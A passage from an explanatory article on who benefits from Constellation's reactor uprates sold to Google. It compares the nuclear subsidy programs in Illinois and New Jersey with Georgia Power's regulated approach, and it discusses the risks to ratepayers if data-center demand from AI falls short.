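Customers in Illinois and New Jersey helped keep some of these reactors open when power prices were low, so they have a further reason to ask who benefits from the reactors.

| Plants | Support | Period | Do customers share in high prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quad Cities and Clinton | Up to $16.50 per MWh | June 2017 to May 2027 | The subsidy shrinks, but there is no refund |
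| Byron, Braidwood and Dresden | Tops up revenue to a set level | June 2022 to May 2027 | Yes, through refunds |
| Salem and Hope Creek | About $10 per MWh | April 2019 to May 2025 | No automatic refund |

Under the second Illinois program, ComEd's customers pay the difference if the three plants earn less than a set amount per megawatt-hour, and Constellation pays the customers if the plants earn more. Power prices jumped soon after the program began, and customers received about $1 billion in bill credits in the first year.

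The set amount for the final year is $34.50 per MWh, and the program covers about 54.5 million MWh a year. If the plants earn $60 per MWh from energy and capacity, for example, customers get back $25.50 per MWh, or about $1.4 billion. After the program ends in May 2027, Constellation keeps that money unless Illinois passes a new law. The company can then sell the output to buyers such as Google, and ComEd's customers lose protection against high prices while data centers add to demand.

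New Jersey customers got a worse deal. They paid about $300 million a year, roughly $1.8 billion in all, to support Salem and Hope Creek, a neighboring reactor that PSEG owns. Constellation and its former parent received part of this through their 43% share of Salem. The payments ended in 2025, and customers have no claim on what Salem earns from Google.

Pennsylvania never passed a similar subsidy, but electricity customers there had paid for Limerick in another way. When the state opened its market to competition in the late 1990s, regulators let PECO, the utility that built the plant, collect about $5.3 billion from customers for investments it might not recover at market prices. Limerick was among the largest of those investments.

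Customers' earlier payments don't give them a legal right to a share of the uprates, and customers did benefit from them, because the reactors kept running and held down both prices and emissions. But customers covered losses in the bad years, and only the second Illinois program gave them a share of the gains in good years. Google's statement that other customers bear none of the cost applies to new spending, not to the earlier payments that helped keep Quad Cities, Byron and Salem available to uprate.

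### The contrast with Georgia Power

If an uprate at a regulated utility such as Georgia Power runs over budget, ratepayers cover whatever part of the overrun the state's Public Service Commission accepts. In return, they pay for the plant's output at cost instead of the market price, and the commission can use revenue from a large customer to reduce other customers' bills.

That is how Google's payments could produce the $900 million in benefits that Georgia Power expects. Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'* (2026), and says growth is already bringing "lower bills for existing customers".

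The risk is much clearer in Georgia's recent history. After years of delays and overruns on the two new reactors at Vogtle, the commission let Georgia Power charge customers about $7.6 billion of its costs. In December 2025 it approved nearly 10,000 MW of new resources, mainly to serve data centers. Georgia Power promised that revenue from large customers would save a typical household at least $8.50 a month from 2029, but ratepayers could be left paying for expensive plants if the data centers don't come.

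Households in Illinois and Pennsylvania are less exposed to cost overruns at a reactor than customers of a regulated utility, but more exposed to shortages in the wholesale market. For the uprates alone, the merchant arrangement protects customers better. For the much larger task of supplying all the new data centers, a careful regulator might do better than PJM's market has so far, though customers can end up paying when a regulated project goes badly, as they did at Vogtle.

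### If AI demand falls short

Google bears most of the risk on the uprates if it needs less electricity than it expected. If its contract price were $80 per MWh and weak demand pushed the market price down to $50, Google would lose about $218 million a year on the 890 MW, while other customers paid the lower price. If the contract lets Google leave early, Constellation's shareholders would bear some of that loss. In either case, households would not pay for the uprates through their bills.

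Customers have less protection from the cost of everything else that utilities and PJM are buying to prepare for data centers. Forecasts alone can raise capacity prices, and there is good reason to doubt the forecasts. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) noted that utilities had asked PJM to plan for 32,000 MW of new large customers by 2028. At about $30 billion per 1,000 MW, building that many data centers in one region would cost around $1 trillion. Utilities have since cut their forecasts sharply.

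Because of this speculative demand, advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone PJM's next auction, due to open on 9 December, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM and its board want to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause. The cap limits how much customers can overpay, but last July it still allowed a bill of $16.4 billion.

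Customers pay for a mistaken capacity forecast one year at a time, but they repay the cost of transmission lines over decades, whether or not the data centers open. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Inside Climate News that this risk is "real and nearly impossible to forecast". Utilities earn a return on the lines they build either way, so they have little reason to question whether a proposed data center will open.
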